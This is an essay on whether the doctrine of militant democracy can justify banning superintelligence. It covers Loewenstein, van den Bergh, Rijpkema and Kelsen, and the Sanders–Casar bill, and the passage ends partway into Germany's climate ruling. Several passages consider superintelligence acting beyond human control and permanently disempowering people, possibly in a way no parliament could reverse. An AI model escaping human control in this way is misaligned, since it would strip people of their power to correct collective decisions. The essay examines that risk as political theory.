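# Militant democracy as an argument for banning superintelligence

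## What militant democracy is and what an AI ban would forbid

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict freedoms, such as the freedom to form parties, when people use those freedoms to destroy it. Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer and political scientist who had left Germany for the United States in 1933, set it out in two articles in 1937. West Germany wrote it into its constitution after the Second World War, and other countries, including Israel and South Korea, have since adopted their own versions.

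Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2025 a broad campaign and two members of the US Congress have asked for a legal ban on building it. Supporters of a ban often argue that people must keep control of their collective future, and a people that has lost this control cannot vote to get it back. If a democracy may forbid a party that would abolish elections, such as the fascist parties of the 1930s, perhaps it may also forbid building an AI that would take control away from voters even if elections continued.

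### Loewenstein's problem and his remedy

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Loewenstein counted only twelve European countries that still had constitutional government that spring, and he had reservations about one of them, Estonia. He was interested in how the others had fallen. He called the mechanism of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city," because fascist parties had learned to seek power legally first and leave the coup for last. They ran for parliament, marched under the right of assembly and published under the freedom of the press, all to discredit and obstruct the institutions that protected them, until those institutions stopped working. A democracy that took its own principles seriously saw no way to refuse them.

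Germany was his main example. After the elections of September 1930, no government could amend the constitution without votes from the parties it wanted to restrain. An emergency decree against political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932, and the state governments that had to enforce it were politically divided. Hitler was then appointed chancellor lawfully, at least in form.

Loewenstein concluded that "democracy must become militant." He anticipated the obvious objection that laws do not kill ideas. The German statute against socialism, in force from 1878 to 1890, had not stopped the Social Democrats from coming back. He answered that socialism was an idea, whereas fascism was only a technique for getting power, and that a state can defeat a technique once it recognises it. This reply is rather weak, because somebody has to decide which movements have ideas and which have only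 techniques, and a government judging its own opponents will be tempted to conclude that they have only techniques.

He also compared the fight against fascism to war. Democracies had suspended constitutional rules during the First World War, few people had seriously objected, and the democracies had survived. He argued that fascists had now declared war on democracy, so temporarily suspending rights was justified again, even if it violated fundamental principles.

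Loewenstein's second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), sets out the remedy and sorts the laws that European democracies had passed against extremists into fourteen groups. He thought outright bans on subversive parties were the most comprehensive and effective. Other laws forbade party uniforms, private militias and the unlicensed possession of weapons, or curbed incitement, false rumours and insults to republican institutions. Some kept extremists out of parliament, the army and the civil service. He also wanted a specially trained political police.

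Legislators wrote most of the party bans in general terms, without naming a party, to keep at least the appearance of equality before the law. The government decided which groups were subversive, though in some countries a court could review the decision. Finland showed both the use and the danger of such general wording. Its parliament passed laws against the Communists in 1930 under heavy pressure from the Lapuans, a semi-fascist movement. When the Lapuans turned to armed rebellion, the government used the same laws against them. Czechoslovakia had the most thorough legislation, but its banned German National Socialists regrouped under a new name and came second in the 1935 election. Loewenstein still counted this as a partial success because the new party had to behave like an ordinary one.

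Loewenstein's awkward example is Estonia, where he said democracy had been preserved "by undemocratic methods", while conceding that since 1934 the president had held almost unlimited powers in a one-party system. He considered this suspension of democracy transitional. Yet he ended the second article by recommending "disciplined", or even "authoritarian", democracy, at least until society had adjusted to the technological age. He explained very well why a democracy might have to defend itself but said much less about when it should stop, which is a problem for anyone who wants to borrow his argument.

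Two features of his list matter for AI. Every measure restrains people as voters, officials, editors or party members, and none forbids anyone to invent something. Some of the measures were constitutional amendments, but none of the fourteen groups contains a rule that later majorities could never repeal.

### The tools West Germany adopted

The drafters of the Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, kept some of this and added to it. Article 21 allows party bans, in which the Federal Constitutional Court declares unconstitutional a party that seeks to impair or abolish the free democratic order. The court has banned two, a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Article 18 allows the forfeiture of rights, in which the court strips individuals of freedoms such as those of the press and assembly if they use them to fight that order. As of 2022 it had never done so. Article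 79 protects the principles of human dignity and democracy with an unamendable clause, which no lawful amendment may remove.

The decision to ban a party thus moved from ministers to judges, which partly answers the worry about governments judging their opponents. Court rulings of this kind are still controversial. According to a critical essay in Verfassungsblog (2026), Romania's Constitutional Court barred the pro-Russian candidate Călin Georgescu from the presidential election after he had won a first round, for reasons that many observers found unconvincing. The essay also describes a push in Germany to ban the far-right Alternative for Germany, which about a fifth of the electorate then supported.

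Scholars now apply the term "militant democracy" to much more than parties and candidates. Kuo (2026), in *The State of (Militant) Democracy*, notes that they have invoked it for Taiwanese rules on disinformation, the regulation of social media companies in the United States, and the Brazilian judiciary's interventions around the 2022 election. He doubts that all of these cases need the concept, and he distinguishes three meanings of the term. It can mean a theory of what a democracy is entitled to refuse, a set of particular measures, or a general outlook in which judges examine restrictions on rights less strictly because democracy is supposedly at stake.

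The case for banning superintelligence needs the theory of militant democracy, but it should avoid the outlook in which the mere mention of a threat to democracy lowers the standard of proof. Under that lower standard, a government could ban superintelligence, or many other things, without showing that the threat is real or that milder measures would fail.

### Three kinds of ban

What a ban would forbid depends on how it defines superintelligence, and definitions vary. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill before Congress, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment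 of humanity. AI might match humans years before it outperforms them, so the wording of a ban matters a good deal.

Under any of these definitions, a ban would mainly target systems that do not yet exist. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, still describes superintelligence as something to "look ahead to". A ban would therefore restrict what companies and researchers may try to build. It need not restrict AI tools for medicine or energy, which many of the campaigners say they want more of.

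People use the word "ban" for at least three different things.

A conditional ban is a prohibition that is meant to end once stated conditions are met. The current example is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, whose signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

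A permanent ban has no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. The current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

An entrenched ban is harder for a later legislature to repeal than an ordinary law. Repeal might require a two-thirds majority or a constitutional amendment. In the most extreme case, the ban would be an unamendable clause, which no lawful procedure could remove.

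This confusion appears in the press release for the Future of Life Institute's statement. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Both descriptions are defensible, because Tegmark is referring to the immediate prohibition and Russell means that developers could go ahead later, once they had shown superintelligence to be safe.

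The Sanders–Casar bill also combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Someone could easily support one part of the bill and oppose the other.

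How long a ban lasts on its own terms is separate from how hard it would be for a later majority to repeal, and probably the most common mistake is to read "permanent" as "irrevocable". A constitution could contain a conditional ban with a procedure for lifting it. If a permanent ban is in an ordinary statute, the next Congress can repeal it in the ordinary way, as it could with the Sanders–Casar bill if that passed. Passage does not look imminent. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, describes the bill as still in committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

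### The argument in five premises

Put together, the reasoning from militant democracy to a ban on superintelligence runs like this:

1. A democracy may refuse a decision that would end its power to correct its decisions.
2. Human control over collective affairs is part of that power, and superintelligence could end it for good.
3. The threat is well enough established to act on.
4. A ban on development is a fitting and necessary means of meeting the threat.
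5. Those who enact the ban may put it beyond ordinary repeal.

This argument is a reconstruction from separate literatures. Searches in late 2026 found no author who makes the whole argument, though someone may have. The works that discuss militant democracy and AI together make different arguments. Wordliczek (2026), in *Can AI Save Democracy?*, discusses militant democracy as one of two possible ways of improving democracy, and the title presents AI as a potential rescuer. Simon, in *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*, considers the political use of AI harmful to liberal democracies, but she treats militant democracy as an earlier erosion of the same liberal democratic principles, which makes it part of the problem and an odd choice of remedy.

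Premise 1 adapts Loewenstein's idea by dropping the requirement of hostile intent. He wrote about movements opposed to constitutions and "intent upon their destruction", and Kuo likewise describes the doctrine as aimed at an internal enemy who uses democratic means against democracy. AI companies are not usually such enemies, and their managers may be sincere democrats. If the doctrine applied only to people with hostile intentions, the argument would fail at the first step. The premise therefore has to concern the outcome: a people has a standing power to revise its earlier decisions peacefully (self-correction, for short), and it may refuse to take a decision that would destroy this power, whoever proposes the decision and however good their intentions.

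Premise 2 draws on writing about AI and political power, which describes two different scenarios that support the same conclusion. In one, a few people control the superintelligence and everybody else loses the means to resist them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, calls this "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy" in an essay excerpted by the Journal of Democracy. In the other, nobody controls the superintelligence. Sanders was referring to this scenario when he asked, in his interview with the Associated Press, whether people really want a system that could act independently of human control.

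Either way the result would be human disempowerment, the permanent loss of humans' effective influence over their collective future. The term applies whether life after the loss is pleasant or dreadful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing China to superintelligence, disputes the idea that the United States must win the race to save liberal democracy. It argues that a successful American project would itself threaten liberal democracy, which grew out of a long tradition of limiting despotic power. If nobody could limit a superintelligence in the same way, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism", under which people might live well but would not govern themselves. The paper leaves open whether someone could design a superintelligence that is compatible with democratic institutions.

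The analogy with 1937 is weakest at premise 3. Loewenstein could point to Italy and Germany, but no country has lost its self-government to a superintelligence, so supporters of a ban rely on forecasts, arguments, and the judgement of people close to the work. Those people describe the risk differently, even when they back the same bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, calls existential catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Scholz's claim, if true, would plainly be enough to act on. Whether Cerón Uribe's is enough depends on how much evidence a democracy needs before it restricts a freedom, and reasonable people disagree about that.

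Premise 4 requires that the ban work against the threat and that no milder measure work as well. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Future of Life Institute's proposal futile as well as dangerous, and a futile ban would not meet the first requirement. OpenAI's objection concerns the second requirement, since it in effect argues that a ban is unnecessary. Its leaders say that humanity must keep control over its own future, which is close to the concern behind premise 2, and they propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. TechRadar reports that the company would raise those limits gradually as safety techniques improve. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in preferring limits to a ban, but its position is coherent, and a defender of premise 4 has to explain why such limits would fail.

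If the argument succeeds up to this point, a legislature may ban the development of superintelligence now. It doesn't yet follow that the legislature may bind its successors. A member of Congress could consistently vote for the Sanders–Casar bill and against a constitutional amendment with the same content, which would take two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states to adopt, and as much again to undo. She may accept premise 3 on today's evidence but want her successors to be free to act on better evidence when they have it. She may also notice that premise 1 can be used against premise 5. If building superintelligence is wrong because it would permanently take a decision away from the people, an unamendable ban looks uncomfortably similar.

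Supporters of entrenchment can reasonably reply that a single careless majority could repeal the ban, and if someone then built superintelligence, restoring the ban would be useless. Entrenching the ban might therefore preserve far more of a democracy's ability to correct itself than it takes away. But this argument is about how far one generation may bind the next, and it needs support that the first four premises do not provide. Loewenstein does not support it either, since he defended suspending rights as a temporary measure. Someone who rejects premise 5 can still accept a ban that lasts only as long as each new majority is willing to keep it.

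## Why a democracy might refuse a decision it could never undo

Under premise 1, a democracy may refuse a decision that would end its power to correct its decisions. Loewenstein's comparison with war gives this premise little support, as Cliteur and Rijpkema explained in *The Foundations of Militant Democracy* (2012). In a war, a whole democracy faces an outside enemy, whereas an anti-democratic party consists of the democracy's own citizens, who may be standing for election lawfully. It is not obvious why a state committed to equal political rights may take theirs away.

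George van den Bergh, a Dutch constitutional lawyer and social democrat, made a better argument in his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam in 1936, a year before Loewenstein's two articles. Loewenstein later praised the lecture in a footnote for its competent review of the law, but he seems to have missed its philosophical argument.

### Van den Bergh's one exception

Van den Bergh first set aside the case he thought easy, a party that plans to seize power by force, which the state may treat as an enemy. The hard case is a party that obeys every law, wins enough seats to change the constitution, and then uses them to abolish democracy. Its members can argue that other parties also want to change the law, and that a state that hears every opinion must also hear theirs. Van den Bergh had believed this himself. That spring he had told a congress of his party that only democratic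 means could defend democracy, but he said in the lecture that he had changed his mind after much thought.

He changed his mind because of another feature of democracy, besides its openness to all opinions. The people who make the decisions also live with the results. When a decision turns out badly, they notice, and they can revoke it because it was theirs. Self-government is therefore a continuous process of correction. Only the decision to abolish democracy falls outside this process, because it removes the people's means of revoking it. So a democracy can treat every other proposal equally and still oppose this one.

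Rijpkema (2015) developed this short passage into a full theory of "democracy as self-correction" in his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Weerbare democratie*. In *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein*, he quotes at length from a forerunner, the French jurist Milan Markovitch, who wrote in 1933 that every lawful change is permissible except one that would suppress the possibility of further change. Markovitch added that it matters little whether the people behind such a change intend this result, which supports leaving hostile intent out of premise 1.

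Many other democratic decisions look just as final. Rijpkema (2012), in *Popper's Paradox of Democracy*, considers a vote to demolish an ancient monument. He argues that the consequences may be irreversible but the decision is not irrevocable, since the same people can later reverse it and try to rebuild. He admits that rebuilding may not restore what they lost. In 2014 a Dutch minister refused to put a windmill from 1787 back on the list of national monuments after a fire and a restoration, because she considered it a replica. Members of parliament protested, and she reversed her decision after four weeks, although the original mill could not be recovered.

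The distinction also applies in worse cases. A democracy that starts a disastrous war cannot bring back the dead, but its voters can still remove the government, make peace and decide differently next time, none of which they could do if they had abolished elections.

However, the distinction also makes premise 1 much narrower than some opponents of superintelligence would like. The premise applies only if superintelligence would destroy voters' ability to decide. Showing that building it would be irreversible or terrible is not enough. If it put most people out of work for good, that might be an excellent reason to ban it, but it would be an ordinary reason, which voters can weigh against the benefits.

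"Irrevocable" is also a little too strong for the cases van den Bergh had in mind, because dictatorships do end. Germany became a democracy again after losing a war, and Spain did so after its dictator died, mostly by negotiation. Rijpkema says that a people can never *peacefully* repair the decision to abolish democracy, but Spain suggests that even this goes too far. A people that abolishes democracy does reliably lose the power to reverse course whenever it chooses, and then depends on luck, violence or the goodwill of its rulers. Human disempowerment is permanent by definition, so it would fit the word "irrevocable" better than any dictatorship so far.

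### What the state may protect

If a state may restrict political freedom to protect self-correction, it needs to know what self-correction consists of. Rijpkema says it depends on three things, two of which he takes from the case law of the German Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights.

Evaluation means that voters regularly judge the government in free and secret elections and can remove it against its will. These elections would be a sham if there were nobody else to vote for, so self-correction also needs political competition, in which other parties develop other policies. Free speech allows people to criticise the government and propose alternatives, and Rijpkema thinks any citizen might have a good one. The state may legitimately ban a party that threatens evaluation, competition or free speech, though he thinks it should normally hold back until the danger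 outweighs the harm a ban would do to democracy.

Van den Bergh's lecture also contains a broader argument, which Rijpkema calls "principled democracy". It requires a party to accept certain inviolable principles, such as freedom of religion and equality before the law, before it may compete. Rijpkema prefers the narrow version because a narrower justification for banning parties carries less risk of abuse. For example, a party that wants to give one church special legal privileges but would leave elections, rival parties and the press alone might lose its place on the ballot under the broad version, but under the narrow one its opponents would have to defeat it in an election.

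Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, thinks that theories focused only on political rights are too narrow, because anti-democrats today tend to dismantle liberal rights while keeping at least the appearance of political ones. His example is Hungary, where the Fidesz party won free and fair elections in 2010 and then used lawful methods, including constitutional amendments, to limit speech, gerrymander electoral districts and undermine the independence of the courts. He argues that anyone relying on such a theory would fail to recognise this as a threat, a difficulty that Rijpkema himself calls the "detection problem". Schupmann would rather have constitutions protect the basic liberal rights that the philosopher John Rawls defended.

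This criticism is weaker against Rijpkema than it may seem. Limits on speech and gerrymandered districts damage free speech and political competition, so a judge applying the three supports would have grounds to object. The more likely problem is timing, because each change may look minor by itself and a judge who waits for a clear threat to self-correction could easily wait too long. A longer list of protected values would let judges act sooner, but it would also give an unscrupulous government more excuses. Given the doctrine's history, the narrow list still seems the better choice.

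In *Democratising militant democracy?*, Nitzschner has nearly the opposite worry. Even a minimal theory has to identify self-correction with particular institutions, usually the existing ones, so anyone who wants to replace those institutions starts to look like an enemy of democracy. He points out that opposition to voting itself could become grounds for repression, and that Rijpkema explicitly accepts this.

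Suppose a party wanted to replace elections with assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Its members might sincerely believe that such assemblies would correct mistakes faster than professional politicians do, and they might be right. Banning the party in the name of self-correction would be strange. Rijpkema can avoid this result, but only by treating elections as a means to self-correction. The test would then be whether the people could still change course after the reform, including by going back to elections.

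### Mill's slave and Popper's footnote

John Stuart Mill had made a similar argument about individuals. He generally wants to leave people free to make their own mistakes, but in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) he says that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void. Mill argues that freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free". The reason for respecting a person's choices is his liberty, and this reason does not support a choice that gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act.

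Replacing the man with a people gives an argument very close to van den Bergh's, and to this extent the analogy works. Citizens who lose a vote accept the outcome partly because they and their fellow citizens govern themselves and will vote again. That gives them no reason to obey a decision to end self-government.

Mill's argument against letting a man sell himself into slavery is in one way stronger when applied to a democracy. The man harms himself, so a state that stops him is protecting him from his own choice, which Mill usually opposed. But if 60 per cent of voters abolish elections, they also take the vote away from the other 40 per cent and from their children. A state that stops them is therefore protecting other people as well.

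The argument's weak point is who gets to refuse. When a man tries to sell himself into slavery, a judge outside the bargain can decline to enforce it. Nobody is outside a people deciding its own constitution in the same sense, so some part of the people has to refuse on behalf of the whole, whether judges, ministers or an earlier generation that wrote the constitution, and the majority can reasonably ask who gave them the right.

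Mill also asks little of his judge, who only has to decline to enforce the slavery contract. He does not propose to silence people who recommend slavery, whereas a party ban stops people from organising long before anyone has voted to abolish democracy. A supporter of an AI ban can answer that, if the danger is real, the refusal has to come earlier than Mill's, because a court can void a contract after it is signed but nobody could remove a superintelligence from power after it had taken control.

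Finally, slavery takes almost everything from a person, while people who have lost the vote may keep their homes, jobs and friends. Mill noted that life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. His argument is strongest against a total surrender of freedom and is little help in judging a partial one.

Writers on militant democracy often also cite Karl Popper's "paradox of tolerance." In a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wrote that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance. He claimed the right to suppress the intolerant if necessary, even by force, because they might refuse to argue and might teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols. But he thought suppression would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep them in check. Van den Bergh's hard case is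 a party that argues politely and obeys the law, so the paradox of tolerance does not settle that case.

The same note contains a more relevant "paradox of democracy", in which a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Rijpkema finds Popper's solution disappointing. He reads Popper as tacitly accepting that democracy is majority rule, then denying anti-democrats its benefits simply because the result would be undesirable. This reading is a bit harsh, and Rijpkema later credited Popper with an underdeveloped version of the idea of self-correction.

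### Kelsen's objection

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had rejected all such arguments in advance. In his 1932 essay *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy"), he asked whether a democracy should defend itself even against a majority united only in wanting to destroy it. He answered that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He wrote that its supporters must stay loyal to their flag while the ship sinks, and hope that the idea of liberty will one day return stronger.

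Kelsen recognized the danger. He called democracy the form of government that defends itself least against its opponents, and thought it seemed condemned to feed its worst enemy at its own breast. He suffered under the Nazi persecution of Jews, yet still opposed militant democracy after 1945. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) explains why by showing how much of his theory of democracy he would otherwise have had to abandon.

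Kelsen believed that nobody has access to absolute values in politics. If he was right, nobody is entitled to impose a political order on others because it is objectively best for them. The only defensible method is to count citizens as equals and follow the majority, because then as few people as possible live under rules they reject. Judges who overrule the majority to save democracy are claiming the superior knowledge that Kelsen thought nobody had. The people are then no longer governing themselves, even if the judges mean well or the majority is about to do something dreadful.

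He did allow the state to forbid the use of force, but not peaceful opinions, even those hostile to democracy. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who does not count himself among the sceptics about militant democracy, regards the problem as "more like a genuine paradox" and advises those sceptics to start from it.

Rijpkema replies by rejecting the definition of democracy as majority rule. Under that definition, a democracy can abolish itself if anti-democrats win a majority. This no longer follows if democracy is government by self-correction. The reply is neat but too quick, because Kelsen could answer that Rijpkema has merely given the name "democracy" to what he wants judges to protect.

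Kelsen's own writings contain a stronger reply. He insisted that the minority must be free to speak and have a full opportunity to become the majority, because what is right today may be wrong tomorrow. That is most of the case for self-correction. A majority that abolishes elections treats its present opinion as final, and if Kelsen was right about values, no political opinion should be treated that way. So his relativism gives the majority no good reason to abolish democracy.

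Even if a people would be wrong to abolish elections, it does not follow that anyone else may stop them. People sometimes have a right to do wrong, and Kelsen's defenders can say that this includes a self-governing people. The best answer is that if a court blocks the abolition of elections, later majorities can still decide almost everything else, whereas if the court allows it, there may be no later majorities. This seems a good reason to side with the court, although Kelsen would not have accepted it, since he refused on principle to judge such measures by their consequences.

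Schupmann makes a related argument against more recent critics of militant democracy. Some recommend better welfare programmes, while others want to involve more citizens in government or persuade anti-democrats to think again. These may all be good ideas, but a country would still have to decide what to do when a popular party is about to abolish democracy lawfully. He argues that doing nothing at that moment degrades democracy no less than a ban would. This argument works well against critics who want democracy to survive, but less well against Kelsen, who had already accepted that it might not.

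Kelsen's optimism is easier to attack than his principle. He expected majorities to restrain themselves and compromise with minorities, without really explaining why they would. Baume and Ragazzoni note that the jurist Hermann Heller was already less hopeful between the wars, and that some minorities, such as religious or linguistic ones, have no realistic chance of governing. They also doubt that anyone can separate opinions from actions as cleanly as Kelsen's tolerance requires. But even if he was wrong about all of this, a court that blocked a majority's decision would still be overruling the people.

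Kelsen's 1932 objection matters less for AI than one might expect, because it concerns a democracy that resists its own majority. If an elected legislature bans superintelligence by ordinary statute, the majority is making the decision, and people who want to build superintelligence can keep campaigning for repeal. A supporter of such a ban can therefore agree with what Kelsen wrote about majorities. The objection would apply in full if a later majority wanted to lift the ban and an unamendable clause prevented it.

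### Who decides who the enemies are

Few political theorists side with Kelsen today. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman do in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), though without his relativism, as Baume and Ragazzoni observe. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman accept that a democracy can take some measures to make itself more secure, but they think that collective self-government always carries some political risk and that the measures must not be more dangerous than the threat.

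Their most distinctive objection is that deciding who counts as an enemy of democracy means deciding who belongs to the political community, and no democratic procedure can coherently do that. The reasoning seems to be that every vote presupposes a list of voters. If the alleged enemies are on the list, they help judge their own case, and if they are not, somebody has already excluded them undemocratically. Since no existing rule can settle the matter either, the choice contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness". Whoever makes it can also treat ordinary rivals as enemies, and so harm democracy as its enemies would.

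Baume and Ragazzoni reply with an example. In a February 2020 referendum, a majority of Swiss voters supported extending the country's anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. For Baume and Ragazzoni, this proves that a democratic procedure can separate acceptable from unacceptable public speech. It does, but it answers only part of the objection. The referendum decided what people may say and do without deciding who belongs to the electorate, and the law's opponents could vote like everyone else.

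Rijpkema's version of militant democracy offers a better reply, because the party ban he defends does not really expel anyone from the political community. He recommends welcoming the banned party's former members back into political life and leaving other parties free to take up its issues. Its supporters can still vote. They lose one organisation and the right to re-establish it, which is a serious loss but much less severe than exile.

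He also wants safeguards on the decision itself. An independent court should decide, with at least one chance of appeal, and an international court such as the European Court of Human Rights should be able to review the result. He thinks the German system, which lets government and parliament request a ban, is political from the start, so the request should come from a prosecutor at some distance from the government. These safeguards would make the decision less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness would remain because a judge would still have to decide how much harm to political competition is too much. Judges make such debatable decisions in every area of law, but a party ban is more worrying than most because it takes away the organisation through which people might have changed the rules used against it.

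Premise 1, as adapted for AI, avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns a type of decision. Nobody has to draw up a list of enemies, and nobody loses the right to vote or has their party banned. But somebody still has to judge which decisions would end self-correction, and if that judgement were arbitrary, the premise would be no better than the doctrine that Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman attack. One way to test whether it is arbitrary is to apply the premise to some decisions that democracies have faced.

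### Joining a larger state, dissolving the state, and handing over the currency

A small democracy could vote to join a larger one and give up any right to leave. Something like this happened when Texas joined the United States. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that Texas could not reconsider or revoke that decision except through revolution or the consent of the states. Such a vote sounds like exactly what van den Bergh thought a democracy may refuse.

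Yet Texans still vote, form parties and criticise the government, and with enough allies elsewhere they can change any federal law. The power to correct decisions has survived, but a larger people now holds it. Van den Bergh's argument leaves open *which* people must keep that power. The most sensible reading is that the citizens must keep it in some form, so a democracy may join another democracy permanently but may refuse to join a dictatorship. The case is less clear if the newcomers would be permanently outvoted in the larger state, because they would have equal votes but very little chance of correcting anything they disliked.

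German judges have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Rijpkema describes how the Federal Constitutional Court, in the name of militant democracy, has resisted further European integration in its rulings on the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties and on a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The court let both treaties stand, but in its 2009 Lisbon ruling it said that Germany's ordinary institutions had no authority to take the country into a European federal state, and that only the German people could decide this. Reserving the decision for the people is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on a theory of sovereignty that does not follow from the idea of self-correction.

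A vote to dissolve the state is sometimes easier to judge, even though it sounds more drastic. Czechoslovakia's parliament voted in 1992 to end the federation, and the following year Czechs and Slovaks had separate states with their own elections, so they could still revise their collective decisions.

Newfoundland is a harder case. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, and its legislature asked Britain to suspend self-government until the island could support itself again. From 1934 an appointed commission governed without a parliament. Britain let voters choose the island's future in two referendums in 1948, and they chose to join Canada. By van den Bergh's test, Newfoundland's democracy was entitled to refuse the 1933 decision, because voters could not revoke it until Britain consulted them. But many people at the time thought the alternative was default and misery,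 and the arrangement did end peacefully. This is a good reason to read premise 1 as permitting a democracy to refuse such decisions, without assuming that refusal is always wise.

The last case is a vote to hand monetary policy to an independent central bank. In 1998 the British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates by statute. Voters cannot dismiss the officials who set the rates, but they can elect a parliament that takes the power back. Elections, party competition and free speech continue as before, so the decision clearly passes. The European Central Bank is a less clear-cut example. Its independence is part of a treaty that the member states can change only unanimously, so the voters of one country cannot revoke it alone unless they leave the European Union. It is fair to criticize this arrangement for making correction slow and difficult, but correction is still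 possible.

A democracy may therefore let people it did not elect, or an AI system, make very important decisions, as long as it can take that power back. But a legal right to take it back is of little use if nobody can exercise it. The British Parliament could repeal the Bank of England's powers and expect the Bank's officials to comply. It is much less clear that a parliament could do the same to a superintelligence.

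## Whether human control is a precondition of self-government

Premise 2 holds that human control over collective affairs is part of a people's power to correct its decisions, and that superintelligence could end this control permanently. The second claim depends on evidence about AI, which the next section assesses. The first is conceptual, and if it is wrong, the premise fails however likely superintelligence is to end human control. Voters already leave interest rates to central bankers, so perhaps a people could still govern itself while machines ran most of its affairs.

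### Three meanings of "precondition"

A precondition of self-government is something without which a people can no longer make and revise its own collective decisions. In ordinary use, "precondition" is looser and covers three different relations.

Self-government consists partly of votes that can remove a government, rival parties and free speech, which are roughly the three supports of self-correction that Rijpkema identified. Taking them away ends self-government immediately rather than causing it to fail later, just as two people stop playing chess once one of them may no longer move.

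Self-government also has causal preconditions, which it needs in order to exist or last. The people must be alive and reasonably safe from invasion and civil war. Rulers may also have to depend on the people's cooperation. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), examines why elites agreed to share power. Part of the reason is that they needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and, as industry grew, educated workers. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars.

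Prosperity and education mostly just make self-government work better. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, and von Knebel quotes a political scientist who calls this the strongest generalisation in his field, but it is only a correlation. India held its first general election in 1951–52, when about one in five Indians could read.

Human control could belong in either of the first two groups, depending on what people mean by it. They may mean that the people have the final say, so that they can change a law, dismiss an official or switch off a machine and expect it to happen. This is part of what self-government consists of, because people don't govern themselves if their votes change nothing, even when the votes are counted honestly. Others may mean that humans do most of the work of running a society, as clerks, soldiers and judges, which is at most a cause of self-government.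 A country whose tax office ran entirely on software would still govern itself if parliament could rewrite the tax code and the software then applied the new one.

Premise 2 is easiest to defend if it is about who has the final say. It is then almost trivial, since it amounts to little more than the claim that a people whose decisions have no effect does not govern itself. That is not a serious problem, because the controversial question is whether superintelligence would take the final say away. The word "human" is slightly misleading, though, because a dictator is human too, and self-government requires that the people have the final say.

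### The expansion problem

If everything useful to democracy counted as a precondition of it, a government could defend almost any policy in democracy's name. It could ban private schools because democracy needs informed citizens, or ban strikes because democracy needs growth. Informed citizens and growth do help democracy, but schooling and strikes are ordinary political questions, on which majorities may change their minds. The government would be treating them as emergencies in which a democracy may restrict freedoms to save itself.

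Things that merely help self-government are easy to exclude from its preconditions, but its causes are harder to exclude because some of them are necessary. No people governs itself after a successful invasion, for example, and a government can present almost any surveillance law as a defence against invasion.

Protecting the historical causes of democracy would lead to stranger results. If mass armies helped people win the vote, a defender of democracy might conclude that the state should keep conscription permanently and ban any weapon that replaces soldiers. Yet Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both continued to hold elections. Similarly, if governments respect workers because they need them, labor-saving tools such as tractors and spreadsheets could also seem to threaten the constitution.

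A sensible rule is to count a cause as a precondition only if the people could not govern themselves without it and nothing else could replace it. Conscription fails this test, because governments without conscripts still needed taxpayers, workers and volunteers. Losing the precondition must also affect whether people can decide at all. If the loss only makes them likely to decide badly, it is a matter for ordinary politics.

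The one difficulty with this rule is a technology that cuts all the ties between rulers and people at about the same time, as some writers fear AI could. A democracy may survive losing any single tie because the others hold, but it might not survive losing them all together.

### The German climate decision

German judges have already had to decide how far a constitution protects people's future freedom. In 2019 the German parliament passed a Climate Change Act, which required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then. The Act left most of the details for the years after 2030 to government decrees. Four groups brought complaints against it, among them German children and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. The case is usually called *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer.

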